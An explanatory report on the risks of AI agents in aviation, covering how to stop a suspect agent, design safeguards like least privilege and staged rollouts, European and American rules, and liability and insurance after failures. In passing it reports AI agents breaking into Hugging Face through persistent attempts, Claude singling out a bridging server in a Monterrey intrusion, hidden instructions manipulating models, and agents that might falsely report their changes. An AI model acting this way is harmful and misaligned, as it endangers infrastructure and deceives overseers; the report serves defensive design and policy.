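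When the model runs on the AI provider's servers, the provider can help by blocking the agent's account. The agent relies on the model to decide what to do next, so the block stops those decisions whichever systems it is attacking. The victim alone may not be able to do that. For example, after Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents, agents went on to attack OpenAI's own network. If an attacker runs a downloaded model on private computers, no provider can block it.

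### What if the response needs the agent?

Stopping an agent is harder when people rely on it. The FAA's SMART tool would be fairly easy to stop because it runs from one site near Washington and only sends recommendations, according to *Flights halted at airports across US due to air traffic control communications* (Funk, 2026). Traffic managers could switch it off and go back to their older software. They would lose its route suggestions at a busy time, but controllers could still keep aircraft apart.

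The router agent would be harder to give up. It might hold the only current record of thousands of settings, so without it engineers might need days to undo the changes. They could block it from changing anything but let it keep reporting what it had done. They would have to check those reports against the routers' actual settings, because a faulty or hostile agent might report falsely.

A sensible rule is to switch off a suspect agent at once if its work only saves time. If it helps keep aircraft apart, staff should first move that work to people or other software, unless the agent's errors are already more dangerous than losing it. Handing the work to people only works if they have practised it. Facilities could check whether they are ready by running one of their yearly exercises with the AI tool switched off.

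### Whom to call

US law requires the FAA to have a process for handling cyber threats to the airspace, including jamming and spoofing. According to PolicyRisk's *National Airspace System Cyber Threat Management Process*, the FAA must coordinate its response to major incidents with other federal agencies, share data about them and track each one until it is closed. The law does not mention AI companies. The FAA's contingency order specifies whom a failing facility must notify, including the military and neighbouring facilities, but it does not name AI companies either. Other arrangements may exist, such as emergency contacts in a supplier's contract.

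The White House rule requires AI companies to notify parties affected by an incident, but it does not cover calls from those parties to the companies. An air navigation service provider would also need to reach the AI company, perhaps before anyone there knew that its model was involved. OpenAI was slow to realise that its model was involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

The response to the military jamming in New Mexico is a better model, because the controller knew whom to contact and those people could stop the jamming. An AI company could set up something similar with a phone line staffed day and night, employees who can block an account without senior approval, and a quick way to match suspicious activity to a customer. It would also have to verify callers, or an attacker could use the line to shut down an AI tool that controllers needed.

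### Restoring flights in stages

After engineers stop the agent, the FAA should release waiting aircraft in stages. Under its ground-stop rules, the command centre should agree a release plan with facilities and airlines if time permits. The FAA could reopen one region at half its normal traffic, check radio and radar against independent sources, and then add flights. If the agent left a program behind, the trouble might return while few aircraft were exposed, and the FAA could stop departures again.

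A GPS receiver may still hold false data after spoofing ends, so crews should confirm its position and time before leaving the gate. If the check fails, the aircraft can wait for a mechanic to reset the receiver, which is much easier on the ground than during the next approach.

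## How should systems that AI agents can reach be designed and approved?

Aviation engineers assume that equipment will fail and design aircraft so that the worst failures are extremely rare. They developed this method for parts that break at random. AI agents can go wrong in other ways, so the method needs additions to cover them.

### How aviation limits failures

*AC 25.1309-1B*, the FAA's guidance for aircraft manufacturers, sorts failures into five classes by the harm they would do. The more harm a failure would do, the rarer it has to be.

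| Class | What the failure does | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconveniences people at most | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly reduces safety margins or adds a little to the crew's work | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly reduces safety margins or adds a lot to the crew's work | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Overloads the crew, or kills or seriously injures a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
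| Catastrophic | Kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Failures of the same instrument can fall into different severity classes. If one pilot's altitude display goes blank, the other pilot can read out the height, so the failure may be minor. If both displays show the same wrong altitude while the aircraft is in cloud, the aircraft could hit the ground. The second failure must therefore be far rarer, and the system must be designed so that no single fault can cause it, however unlikely that fault is.

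The figure of one in a billion comes from British regulators' work on Concorde. They wanted all catastrophic system failures together to happen less than once in 10 million flight hours. Analysing them all together was impractical, so they made a round guess of at most 100 kinds of failure and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one in a billion flight hours. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe, but it warns that meeting it is not enough if experience shows the failure can happen.

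Testing cannot prove that software is this reliable. To show with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need to run it for about 3 billion hours without a failure. With 10,000 copies running day and night, that would take 34 years. For complex systems, the FAA instead accepts evidence of a disciplined development process, which must be stricter where a failure would do more harm. Under the main software standard, DO-178, developers link each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it.

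No commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026). That record does not count crashes in which software correctly carried out a dangerous requirement, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Why learned software is hard to fit in

A neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, learns from examples, so its developers never write down most of what it does. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier technical report that describes the link between a network's requirements and its implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". Nobody can point to the part of the network that carries out a particular requirement. This is a larger problem than randomness, because a finished network usually gives the same answer to the same input. Agents built on language models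 are harder still, because they may handle the same request differently each time.

Aviation grades software development from level A, for catastrophic failures, to level E, for failures with no safety effect. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), researchers have shown that learned systems can meet existing standards up to level C for a few uses, such as recognising runway signs. Above that level, the usual checking methods are not enough.

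Christensen and colleagues offer a way around this for one task. They worked on simplified versions of ACAS X, the planned successor to the TCAS collision avoidance system. The designers of ACAS X have already calculated a table of the best advice for a vast number of encounters between aircraft, but it takes up hundreds of gigabytes, and a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can compress the table, but it makes some mistakes. The team ran the network on every entry and stored the correct advice for the entries it got wrong in a small second table, which the system checks first. In the best designs, the network was right at least 97% of the time, and the second table corrected the rest.

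The solution depends on having a complete list of right answers, which doesn't exist for an agent that reads error messages and decides how to repair a network. The solution also guarantees only that the system matches the original table, so any mistake in the table would remain. But the general idea still applies to such agents. A simple component that engineers can check fully should be able to override a learned component that is too complex to check fully.

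The FAA's safety analysis covers outside events such as lightning and bird strikes but explicitly leaves out sabotage. Unlike lightning or a bird, an attacker looks for the weakest part of an aircraft, and an agent determined to finish its task may do the same. If a barrier stops 999 attempts in 1,000, one random fault will almost certainly not get through, but an agent that makes 1,000 different attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed this kind of persistence. A failure probability is therefore of little use for judging the risk from an agent unless designers also limit how often it can try.

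### Why two of the same is not enough

Suppose an aircraft has two navigation channels, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both channels fail in the same hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in 10 billion. That is one-tenth of the maximum allowed for a catastrophic failure.

If 1% of each channel's failures had a cause that also disabled the other channel, such as the loss of a shared power supply, both would fail together about once in 10 million hours. That is a thousand times more often and far outside the limit.

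| Share of failures that hit both channels | Both fail in the same hour |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.01% | About 1 in a billion |
| 1% | About 1 in 10 million |
| All, as with the same fault in identical software | 1 in 100,000 |

A third identical channel would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too. A different kind of backup could help a great deal, even if it were less reliable. If the second channel failed ten times as often as the first but shared none of its weaknesses, both would fail together about once in a billion hours, a hundred times less often than two channels as reliable as the first that share 1% of their failures. This is why a second GPS receiver protects less against jamming than a ground beacon does, and why the backup for Britain's flight-plan system did not help in 2023. The FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the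 manufacturer can show they are independent.

Systems with different designs can still fail together. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult. AI models may have even more faults in common, since developers train them on much of the same text. Thapa and colleagues warn that shared suppliers can also expose otherwise independent organisations to the same fault. A second copy of a model is a particularly weak check on the first, because hidden instructions that manipulate one may well work on the other.

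Hidden faults also make the calculation inaccurate. If staff test a backup only every 1,000 hours, it will be broken without anyone knowing about 0.5% of the time. Even with no shared causes of failure, the main channel would then fail while the backup was already broken about once in 20 million hours. A controller who has not worked without the computer for years is also an untested backup.

### Designing for an agent

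The contractor's agent that maintains routers in an air traffic network is a useful test case because it needs some power to make changes. Thapa and colleagues describe "bounded deployment", in which designers limit an AI system's permissions and connections, keep a way to undo its actions, and require human approval at important points.

The contractor should give the agent only the access the job needs. The agent might have to read the settings of every router, but it only needs to change one site at a time and does not need email. Its password could expire at the end of each job. These limits constantly interrupt the work, and a busy engineer may eventually give the agent full access. The network's owner also has to know who and what can log in. The FAA has a plan for "zero trust", an approach that continuously checks every user, device and program. GAO found that the plan did not explain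 how the agency would identify everyone and everything using its mission-critical systems.

An AI that only gives advice should have no connection through which it could send a command. Engineers can enforce this with a one-way link, a device that physically lets data out of a control network and nothing back in. Someone then has to copy accepted advice across by hand, which is slow and leads to typing mistakes. That person may also miss bad advice. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) notes that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate how often crews or mechanics make errors, so a designer cannot assume that a reviewer will catch 999 of every 1,000 bad recommendations.

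Digital signatures let a receiver confirm who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. They would make it much harder for an outsider to send a false clearance by data link, but they would not stop an agent that holds a valid key from sending a harmful command. They are probably the most expensive measure here, because aircraft that may fly for another 25 years would need new equipment and countries would have to agree on whose keys to trust. Crews would still need voice radio, because an expired key could make a real clearance look false.

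Separate networks limit how far a faulty agent or an intruder can get. In the Monterrey attack, the server that Claude picked out was valuable because it joined the office network to the industrial one. Keeping networks apart means paying for extra equipment, and repairs take longer when engineers cannot connect from home. Two networks that exchange no data may still depend on the same fibre line or power supply.

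Changes should go out in stages. The agent might update one router on the first day, two on the second and four on the third, doubling the number each day if nothing goes wrong. It would reach all 3,648 routers in the FAA's conversion programme on the twelfth day. However, a security fix would also take twelve days, and attackers could exploit the flaw in routers still waiting for it. Each router should also return to its old settings unless an engineer confirms the change within a few minutes. Many network devices can already do this, and it works even when a bad setting has cut off the engineer's connection.

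Stages would not have been enough in November 2026, when work at one site in Arkansas disturbed 17 regional centres. Each site also needs a limit on how many messages it can send to the rest of the network. A simple program can enforce that limit whatever the agent decides. However, a limit set too low would block legitimate messages in an emergency.

Finally, people need to practise working without the AI. The FAA employs over 14,000 controllers. Two days of practice a year for each would take 28,000 working days, about what 125 full-time controllers work in a year, and the service is already short of staff. The practice would be more useful if the FAA first worked out which systems controllers can't do without. The FAA has started on this. GAO reports that in September 2024 it ran a test to find the minimum equipment and settings needed to keep flights safe after a cyberattack on several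 systems.

Giving a router agent only the access it needs and introducing its changes in stages look like the best-value safeguards, because they require little new equipment and reduce the harm from both mistakes and attacks. Cryptographic signatures on data link messages would protect against more outside attackers, but airlines and governments would need many years to introduce them.

### Is it safer to keep the old systems?

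One response is to leave old equipment as it is. An AI agent has few ways into a 1990s radar computer with no internet connection, and the November failure happened during an upgrade.

But old systems also carry risks. GAO lists unsupported operating systems and outdated software among the weaknesses that attackers have exploited in aviation, and the FAA told GAO that securing ageing technology is a challenge. The FAA did not log administrators' actions on some systems, and it said that some of these could not be configured to do so. An old system may therefore be harder to monitor, even if it is also harder to get into. It can also be fragile, like the older routers that the November flood overwhelmed.

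AI may also remove some risks. Christensen and colleagues describe TCAS as prone to false alerts that add to pilots' work, and ACAS X aims to reduce these alerts. According to a blog post on EASA's latest concept paper, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the agency proposes that an AI that clearly makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This seems reasonable if the benefit has been measured in service. Relying on a developer's forecast would be risky, because a lower level means less checking of the system that is supposed to deliver the benefit.

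Modernisation probably makes air traffic control safer in the long run, but the years when old and new equipment run side by side may be the most dangerous. That is a reason to keep AI agents' access especially narrow during the changeover.

### Europe's rules

Europe has no finished rules specifically for AI in aviation. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It sets general standards for showing that an AI system works as intended, that people can oversee it and that its use is ethical. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb. A second proposal will apply the standards to each part of aviation. EASA intends to amend several regulations, including those for air traffic management and airports.

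EASA sorts AI by how much it does without a person. At Level 0 it processes information in the background. At Level 1 it assists people, as SMART does. At Level 2 it can act while a person oversees it, and at Level 3 it acts with little or no human involvement. The router agent would probably be at Level 2 if an engineer watched it and at Level 3 if it worked alone overnight.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying it will at first limit how critical an AI system's job can be. Under the proposal, safety-related systems would not be allowed to keep learning while in use, so developers would have to train them beforehand and release updates through controlled changes. Andrew Mitchell, who heads training at a flight school, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 before 2035, and none before 2050 for systems that people cannot override.

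The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. It argues that humans must remain the only decision-makers and that "black box" systems, whose reasoning nobody can follow, are unsuitable for safety work. Keeping decisions with humans fits today's AI agents well, but ruling out every black box may go too far. The collision avoidance network is a black box, yet Christensen and colleagues could still check its answer to every entry in the table.

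EASA's latest concept paper, released on 3 June 2026, goes further than the proposal by covering Level 3 applications. EASA (2026) says these could include operations with the human user "not present". The agency took comments until 12 August. The paper is guidance for future rules and is not yet binding.

Contractors may adopt agents as maintenance tools long before any of this takes effect. EASA believes a tool may need no special approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but should need it if people rely on the output unchecked. Whether the router agent needed special approval would then depend largely on whether an engineer examined each setting or just clicked "accept".

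The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI, affects aviation indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that new aviation rules on AI used for safety must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to those requirements. The Brussels Times reports that in 2026 the EU delayed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. EASA's timetable probably matters more to airlines and air navigation service providers than these dates do, because their detailed duties will come from EASA's rules.

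Europe's information-security rules for aviation, known as Part-IS, have applied to airport operators and aircraft designers since 16 October 2025, and to airlines and air navigation service providers since 22 February 2026. Jones Day's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that organisations must assess security risks that could affect safety, including those from suppliers, and be able to detect and recover from incidents. They have 18 months from February 2026 to comply fully, and fines can reach 4% of annual turnover. These duties apply whether an intruder is a person or an AI. Because Part-IS concerns safety, it may not cover a failure that only stops check-in, although a separate EU cybersecurity law, NIS 2, may.

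### American rules and the July 2026 audit

The FAA has a plan for approving AI but no complete set of rules. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes AI that stops learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning in use. The roadmap proposes starting with lower-risk uses and building on experience. In August 2024 the FAA proposed permanent rules to protect aircraft from electronic intrusion. It had not finalized them by July 2026, and in the meantime it sets special conditions for individual aircraft designs.

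Guidance on AI in operational technology is voluntary. In December 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA published principles for its use there with Australian and other partners. The agencies advise operators to send data out to an AI system and avoid giving it permanent access to their equipment, and they warn against letting language models make safety decisions. An airport could follow both recommendations for its baggage system or runway lights without waiting for aviation regulators.

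GAO's July 2026 audit (GAO-26-107693) suggests that the FAA's written procedures are better than its practice. The procedures for approving aircraft and securing ground systems matched all the main practices GAO looked for. But of the eight FAA systems GAO examined, only one had a current security authorisation, the formal decision that a system is secure enough to operate. Two were running without ever having had one, four had missed their yearly assessments, and one had missed both its yearly assessment and its three-yearly renewal. Eight systems are too few to give a reliable rate for the whole agency, although GAO chose most of them at random.

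The FAA had fully met three of the seven objectives in its plan to defend its networks. Seven of its offices shared the work, but only one could show GAO that it was tracking its progress. In a new strategy adopted in March 2026, the agency promised a central plan and ways to measure results.

GAO made four recommendations to the FAA, all of which the Department of Transportation accepted. It made another to the Transportation Security Administration, whose cybersecurity plan dates from 2018. Two of the FAA recommendations concern the zero-trust plan, which the agency had not updated since August 2023. Under federal guidance on zero trust, agencies should identify the programs that use their systems as well as the people. An AI agent is such a program, so the FAA would need to identify it before limiting what it may do.

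## Who compensates passengers, airlines and others after a failure?

People hurt in an air crash can usually claim from an organisation able to pay, whether the cause was a tired controller, a hacker or an AI. Computer failures have mostly caused delays, for which people are entitled to less compensation by law. A passenger who arrives a day late often gets a refund or a hotel room at most.

### When an airline pays for death or injury

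On most international journeys, the Montreal Convention of 1999 determines what an airline owes its passengers. The airline owes the first part of a claim for death or injury even if it did nothing wrong. Since 28 December 2024, the limit on this strict liability has been 151,880 special drawing rights, or about $202,500, according to ICAO's *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999* (2024). Special drawing rights are a unit of account defined by the International Monetary Fund.

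The rest of the claim has no upper limit, according to the standard ticket notice in IATA (2024). But the airline can avoid paying it by showing that it was not negligent, as the law firm Deneys explains, or that someone else alone caused the harm. Putting the burden of proof on the airline favours passengers, because most people who sue for negligence have to prove it.

Suppose a false satellite signal leads an airliner into a hillside, and one family proves losses of $3 million. Whether a person or an AI sent the signal, the airline owes the first $202,500, and it owes the other $2.8 million unless it can prove that it took reasonable care, for example by training its crews to recognise spoofing. Reasonable care becomes harder to prove as the danger becomes better known.

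The family must also show that an "accident" caused the death. In 1985 the US Supreme Court defined the word, under an earlier treaty, as an unexpected or unusual event external to the passenger. Courts have generally counted hijackings and bombings as accidents, so they would very probably count a crash that an attacker caused with false data.

Compensation is harder to get for fright without physical injury. American courts do not award it under the treaty, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that passengers can recover for a psychological injury if medical evidence shows that it is serious enough. After a near miss, two passengers from the same row could therefore get different outcomes if one sued in Vienna and the other in New York.

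The treaty does not cover a purely domestic American trip, so the family would have to prove negligence under state law. EU law extends the treaty's rules to domestic flights by EU airlines.

### When a flight is only late

The Montreal Convention also covers delay, up to 6,303 special drawing rights (about $8,400) per passenger, but the passenger must prove a financial loss. The airline owes nothing if it took every measure that could reasonably be expected of it. An airline whose aircraft sat at the gate during a four-hour FAA ground stop has a complete defense for those four hours, but a weaker one for a passenger still stranded on the third day when other airlines had empty seats.

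Under a 2004 EU regulation and later court rulings, passengers can also claim fixed sums of €250 to €600, depending on distance, if the airline cancels their flight at short notice or they arrive at least three hours late. EU lawmakers have since worked on changing the thresholds. The airline does not owe these sums if "extraordinary circumstances" caused the disruption and it could not reasonably have avoided them. Air traffic control restrictions normally qualify. In 2019 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the exception after check-in computers failed for hours at a terminal of New York's JFK airport. An attack like the one on Collins Aerospace would probably qualify too.

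By contrast, running its own computers is part of an airline's normal business. If an airline's AI scheduling agent cancelled 200 flights by mistake, the airline would have great difficulty arguing that the failure was extraordinary.

| Rules | If the airline caused the delay | If the cause lay outside the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Convention | Proven losses up to about $8,400 | Usually nothing |
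| EU, and Britain's similar rules | New flight or refund, meals, hotel, and a fixed sum | New flight or refund, meals and hotel |
| United States | Refund for those who give up the trip, plus whatever the airline has promised | Refund for those who give up the trip |

Airlines' duty under European law to provide meals and hotels applies whatever the cause, and the Court of Justice refused to cap it after a volcanic ash cloud closed airspace in 2010. Airlines consider this unfair. After NATS's flight-plan failure in Britain in 2023, they had to house the stranded passengers and complained that they could not recover the money from NATS.

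In the United States, passengers can get a refund for a long delay only if they decide not to travel. The Department of Transportation had planned to require airlines to pay passengers cash for delays the airlines caused, but it dropped the plan in 2025. Even that plan would not have helped passengers caught in the November 2026 ground stop.

### Suing the US government

A claim over an FAA controller's mistake is a claim against the United States. Governments are traditionally immune from such claims, but Congress partly gave up that immunity in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, after a bomber crashed into the Empire State Building. A claimant must show that a federal employee's negligence caused death, injury or loss of property, and that a private person would be liable for the same conduct under state law. Strict liability is not available, according to McAllister's *Maximizing Safety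 Under NextGen* (2014).

Claimants generally must file with the agency within two years and give it six months to respond before they can sue, and a judge decides the case without a jury (Fox Rothschild, 2026). The Act also excludes the employees of independent contractors, so someone injured by an L3Harris technician's mistake would have to sue the company or show that the FAA's own staff negligently supervised it.

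The most important limit is the "discretionary function" exception, which protects policy choices, even bad ones. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Gaubert* (1991) that it covers conduct involving judgement or choice if the choice rests on social, economic or political considerations. In *Alinsky v. United States* (2005), an appeals court held the FAA immune because it had hired a private company to provide controllers in order to save money, even though the controller was inexperienced. Mahoney (2025) concludes in *Aviation Collisions* that successful claims usually rest on a breach of the FAA's manual for controllers, which leaves them no choice on many points.

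McAllister describes two cases from when controllers passed on most information by voice. In *American Airlines v. United States* (1969), an airliner descended too low in bad weather and crashed. Controllers had told the crew about the weather, so the court blamed only the pilots and the airline paid. In *Webb v. United States* (1994), FAA staff gave misleading answers to a pilot who asked about the weather, and the court found the FAA negligent.

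### Does automation protect the government?

McAllister argues that automation puts errors beyond the Act's reach. If the pilot in *Webb* had received the weather through an automatic feed, no employee would have given a wrong answer. The claimant would have had to challenge earlier decisions about which system to buy, how to secure it and how much to spend, which are the kind of choices the exception protects.

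One of McAllister's examples is a terrorist who is able to hack ADS-B because the government never developed security rules for it. She thinks the government would probably escape liability even if it had known of the weakness and left it alone to save money. It could be liable only if it had broken a binding rule it had set for itself.

Even proof that a rule was broken may not be enough to win compensation. In *Wojciechowicz v. United States* (2008), an aircraft hit a mountain in Puerto Rico, killing a family. An FAA order required facilities in "mountainous terrain" to use a map display that might have prevented the crash, but the local facility didn't have one. The court accepted that the FAA was genuinely unsure whether the order applied there, and it also blamed the pilot for flying into cloud.

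The argument is persuasive for design and security but less so for maintenance, because deciding to provide a service is a policy choice and maintaining the equipment often is not. In *Indian Towing* (1955), the Supreme Court held that the government could be liable for the Coast Guard's failure to maintain a lighthouse lamp. A technician's failure to restore the backup for an automated weather feed would be much like that.

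McAllister also expected controllers to become supervisors of an automatic system. That has happened much less than she foresaw, and controllers still have a duty to keep aircraft apart. Mahoney says the United States will very likely be liable if a controller lets two aircraft under instrument flight rules collide. If SMART overloaded a controller by sending too many aircraft into one sector, and two of them collided, the decision to adopt SMART after a short trial would probably be immune. The controller's failure to keep the aircraft the required distance apart would probably not be, so the families could still recover damages on that basis.

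Claimants may also be able to base a case on the government's own security rules. If an intruder caused a crash through one of the FAA systems that had no security authorisation, the victims' families could argue that the FAA had broken a mandatory rule. They would still have to prove that the authorisation process would have stopped the intruder, which could be very difficult.

### Two collisions

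On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. Some families sued the airline and the US government that September. In December 2025 the government admitted in court that it had breached its duty of care to the victims and that this breach had caused the collision. It said a controller had not followed the procedure for letting pilots keep apart by sight, and the helicopter crew had failed to see and avoid the jet. It also suggested that others might share the blame.

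These were failures to do what the rules required, so the policy exception gave the government little protection. The FAA had also placed a helicopter route very close to the jet's approach path. The government could have resisted a claim based on that choice alone much more easily, which supports McAllister's argument.

American and its regional affiliate PSA had wanted the government to share or cover whatever they might owe the families. They settled those claims in August 2026, according to *Feds Settle American Airlines Claims Over DC Midair Collision* (Chiem, 2026). El Balad's *لم ينجُ أحد .. الجيش الأمريكي يكشف تفاصيل تصادم طائرة مدنية بمروحية* describes an Army report, written in May, that blamed failings at every level of air traffic management. The Army has an obvious interest in blaming the FAA, but it hardly matters to the families which agency was more at fault, since the United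 States is the defendant for both.

The legal aftermath of the 2002 Überlingen collision lasted much longer. The collision happened over Germany, but Skyguide, the Swiss air navigation service provider, was controlling the traffic. In 2006 a court in Konstanz held Germany liable to the Russian airline that had lost its aircraft. The court found that air traffic control was a task of the German state and that Germany had never validly handed it over to Skyguide. Germany appealed, but the parties settled in 2013 before a higher court could rule. In contrast to the American rule on contractors, the Konstanz court's reasoning means that a state that lets someone else run its airspace may still have to pay for the mistakes.

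In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide and acquitted four other employees. Three of the managers received suspended prison sentences and the fourth a fine. The case concerned the practice of leaving one controller alone at night, which managers had tolerated. The convictions are a warning to anyone considering cutting staff because an AI tool seems to make them unnecessary.

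Some families also sued the American companies that made the collision avoidance equipment. Spanish courts held the companies liable, and Spain's Supreme Court upheld the result in 2015. The crew of the Russian airliner had disobeyed a correct instruction from that equipment. The maker of an advisory system may therefore be liable even when following its advice would have prevented the accident.

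### Boeing and the single sensor

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Software called MCAS was supposed to push the nose down if the aircraft was climbing too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. In both crashes that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

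MCAS was a simple program, not an AI, but an AI component that relied on a single spoofed or faulty source could fail in the same way. Blaming the false data would be a poor defence for its maker. Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS as only a "major" failure, partly because it assumed pilots would react within seconds.

In 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensatory damages in the Ethiopian Airlines cases, and the families gave up their claims for punitive damages. Juries therefore decide only how much Boeing owes. The first jury awarded about $28 million to one victim's family in November 2025. A third trial was about to begin in August 2026, more than seven years after the crash (Wood, 2026, *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial*).

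Airlines recovered money too, because they were Boeing's customers and could bargain with it. Boeing's 2021 agreement with US prosecutors set aside $1.77 billion for airlines that could not use their aircraft. Passengers whose flights were cancelled during the grounding had no contract with Boeing, and the fund did not cover them.

### Europe's new rules for software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products newly placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly defines software as a product. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), this covers AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the start date in May from 10 December to 9 December.

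An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Most claimants could still fail to prove a defect inside a neural network, so the directive makes proof easier. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption.

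Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that Sweden believes these presumptions reverse the burden of proof in practice. That seems a little strong, since claimants still have to establish something first, but it may often be true of AI.

Suppose an AI agent exploits a security flaw in a navigation receiver, and passengers are hurt. Under the directive, the manufacturer owes them full compensation if the flaw made the receiver less safe than the public could expect, even though someone else carried out the attack (Council of the European Union, 2024). The manufacturer also remains liable if it could have supplied a necessary security update and did not. A contract cannot limit what the manufacturer owes to an injured person.

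Manufacturers can still avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although Finland will not allow this defence. They are also not liable if the law required the feature that made the product defective. A regulator's approval of a design would not normally count as such a requirement.

The new rules will apply to aviation only gradually. Aircraft and equipment already on the market stay under the 1985 directive unless someone substantially modifies them. An update that adds an AI with a new function and a new kind of hazard could count as a substantial modification, but a routine security fix would not. Most claims also expire ten years after the product reaches the market, and an airliner can fly much longer than that.

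Countries must also write the directive into national law, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished in late summer, and found no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December. A directive generally does not bind a private company until national law contains it, so an Irish claimant may have to rely on older law for a while.

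Germany's version lets courts order disclosure from third parties as well as from the defendant, which could help establish whether an AI was involved. A passenger who sued only an equipment maker might therefore obtain an AI provider's records. However, the provider could refuse to reveal trade secrets, and a third party's refusal does not create a presumption that the product was defective.

For most victims of an airport outage, the directive's exclusions matter more than any of this. Only individuals can claim, so airlines and airports cannot. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data. It excludes property used only for work, data used for work, and "pure economic loss", meaning lost money that does not result from injury or property damage, such as the cost of a missed connection.

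Companies must therefore rely on contracts or on national laws about fault. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the European Commission withdrew a planned separate directive on AI liability in 2025. Britain may follow the EU in treating software and AI as products. Its Law Commission proposed this in October 2026 and expects to report in late 2027.

### Delta and CrowdStrike

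On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines recovered more slowly than its rivals and cancelled about 7,000 flights. It estimated its losses at over $500 million and sued CrowdStrike in Georgia that October.

CrowdStrike says its contract with Delta caps its liability in the single-digit millions. If so, Delta could recover less than 2% of what it says it lost. CrowdStrike also blames Delta's own systems for the slow recovery.

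Caps of this kind are normal in software contracts because a supplier that charges a customer a few million dollars a year could not accept unlimited responsibility for the customer's whole business at that price. But under Georgia law, a cap generally does not protect a company from liability for its own gross negligence. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. In May 2025 a judge allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, without deciding whether they were true.

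A supplier whose AI agent sent one bad setting to thousands of routers at once could face the same allegation. Changing one router first takes little effort and is well-known advice, so a supplier that skipped this step might struggle to keep its liability cap.

Suppliers to the US government may have another defense. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a contractor can escape liability for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. This defense could help the maker of a routing tool that the FAA had specified in detail, but it would offer little protection to a contractor whose technician installed equipment incorrectly.

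A group of passengers who sued CrowdStrike over their delayed and cancelled flights did worse than Delta. A federal judge in Texas dismissed their case in June 2025, holding that a 1978 law deregulating the airlines blocks state-law claims connected with airline services, even though CrowdStrike is not an airline.

### What insurers leave out

Whether a successful claimant gets paid often depends on insurance. Airlines' ordinary policies cover accidents, but a standard clause, AVN 48B, excludes war, hijacking, sabotage and other malicious acts. Airlines buy much of this cover back separately, but insurers can withdraw it quickly. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers gave seven days' notice that they were cancelling war cover for harm to people on the ground. They then offered it again with a limit of $50 million, and governments had to step in to keep airlines flying.

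If an aircraft crashed after its navigation data went wrong, the ordinary insurer might blame an attack, while the war insurer might blame a fault. Many policies deal with this by requiring each insurer to pay half of the aircraft's value until the cause is known. An AI agent acting without instructions would raise a newer problem, because "malicious" normally describes a person's intention and there may be no person who intended harm. The ordinary insurer would probably have to pay, but the wording has not really been tested.

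Cyber insurance covers some of what airline policies leave out, but it has its own exclusions. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required separate cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function, which might include an attack on air traffic control. Many cyber policies also exclude failures of outside infrastructure, such as telecommunications networks and satellites. That would rule out claims for GPS jamming and perhaps for failures of the FAA's network.

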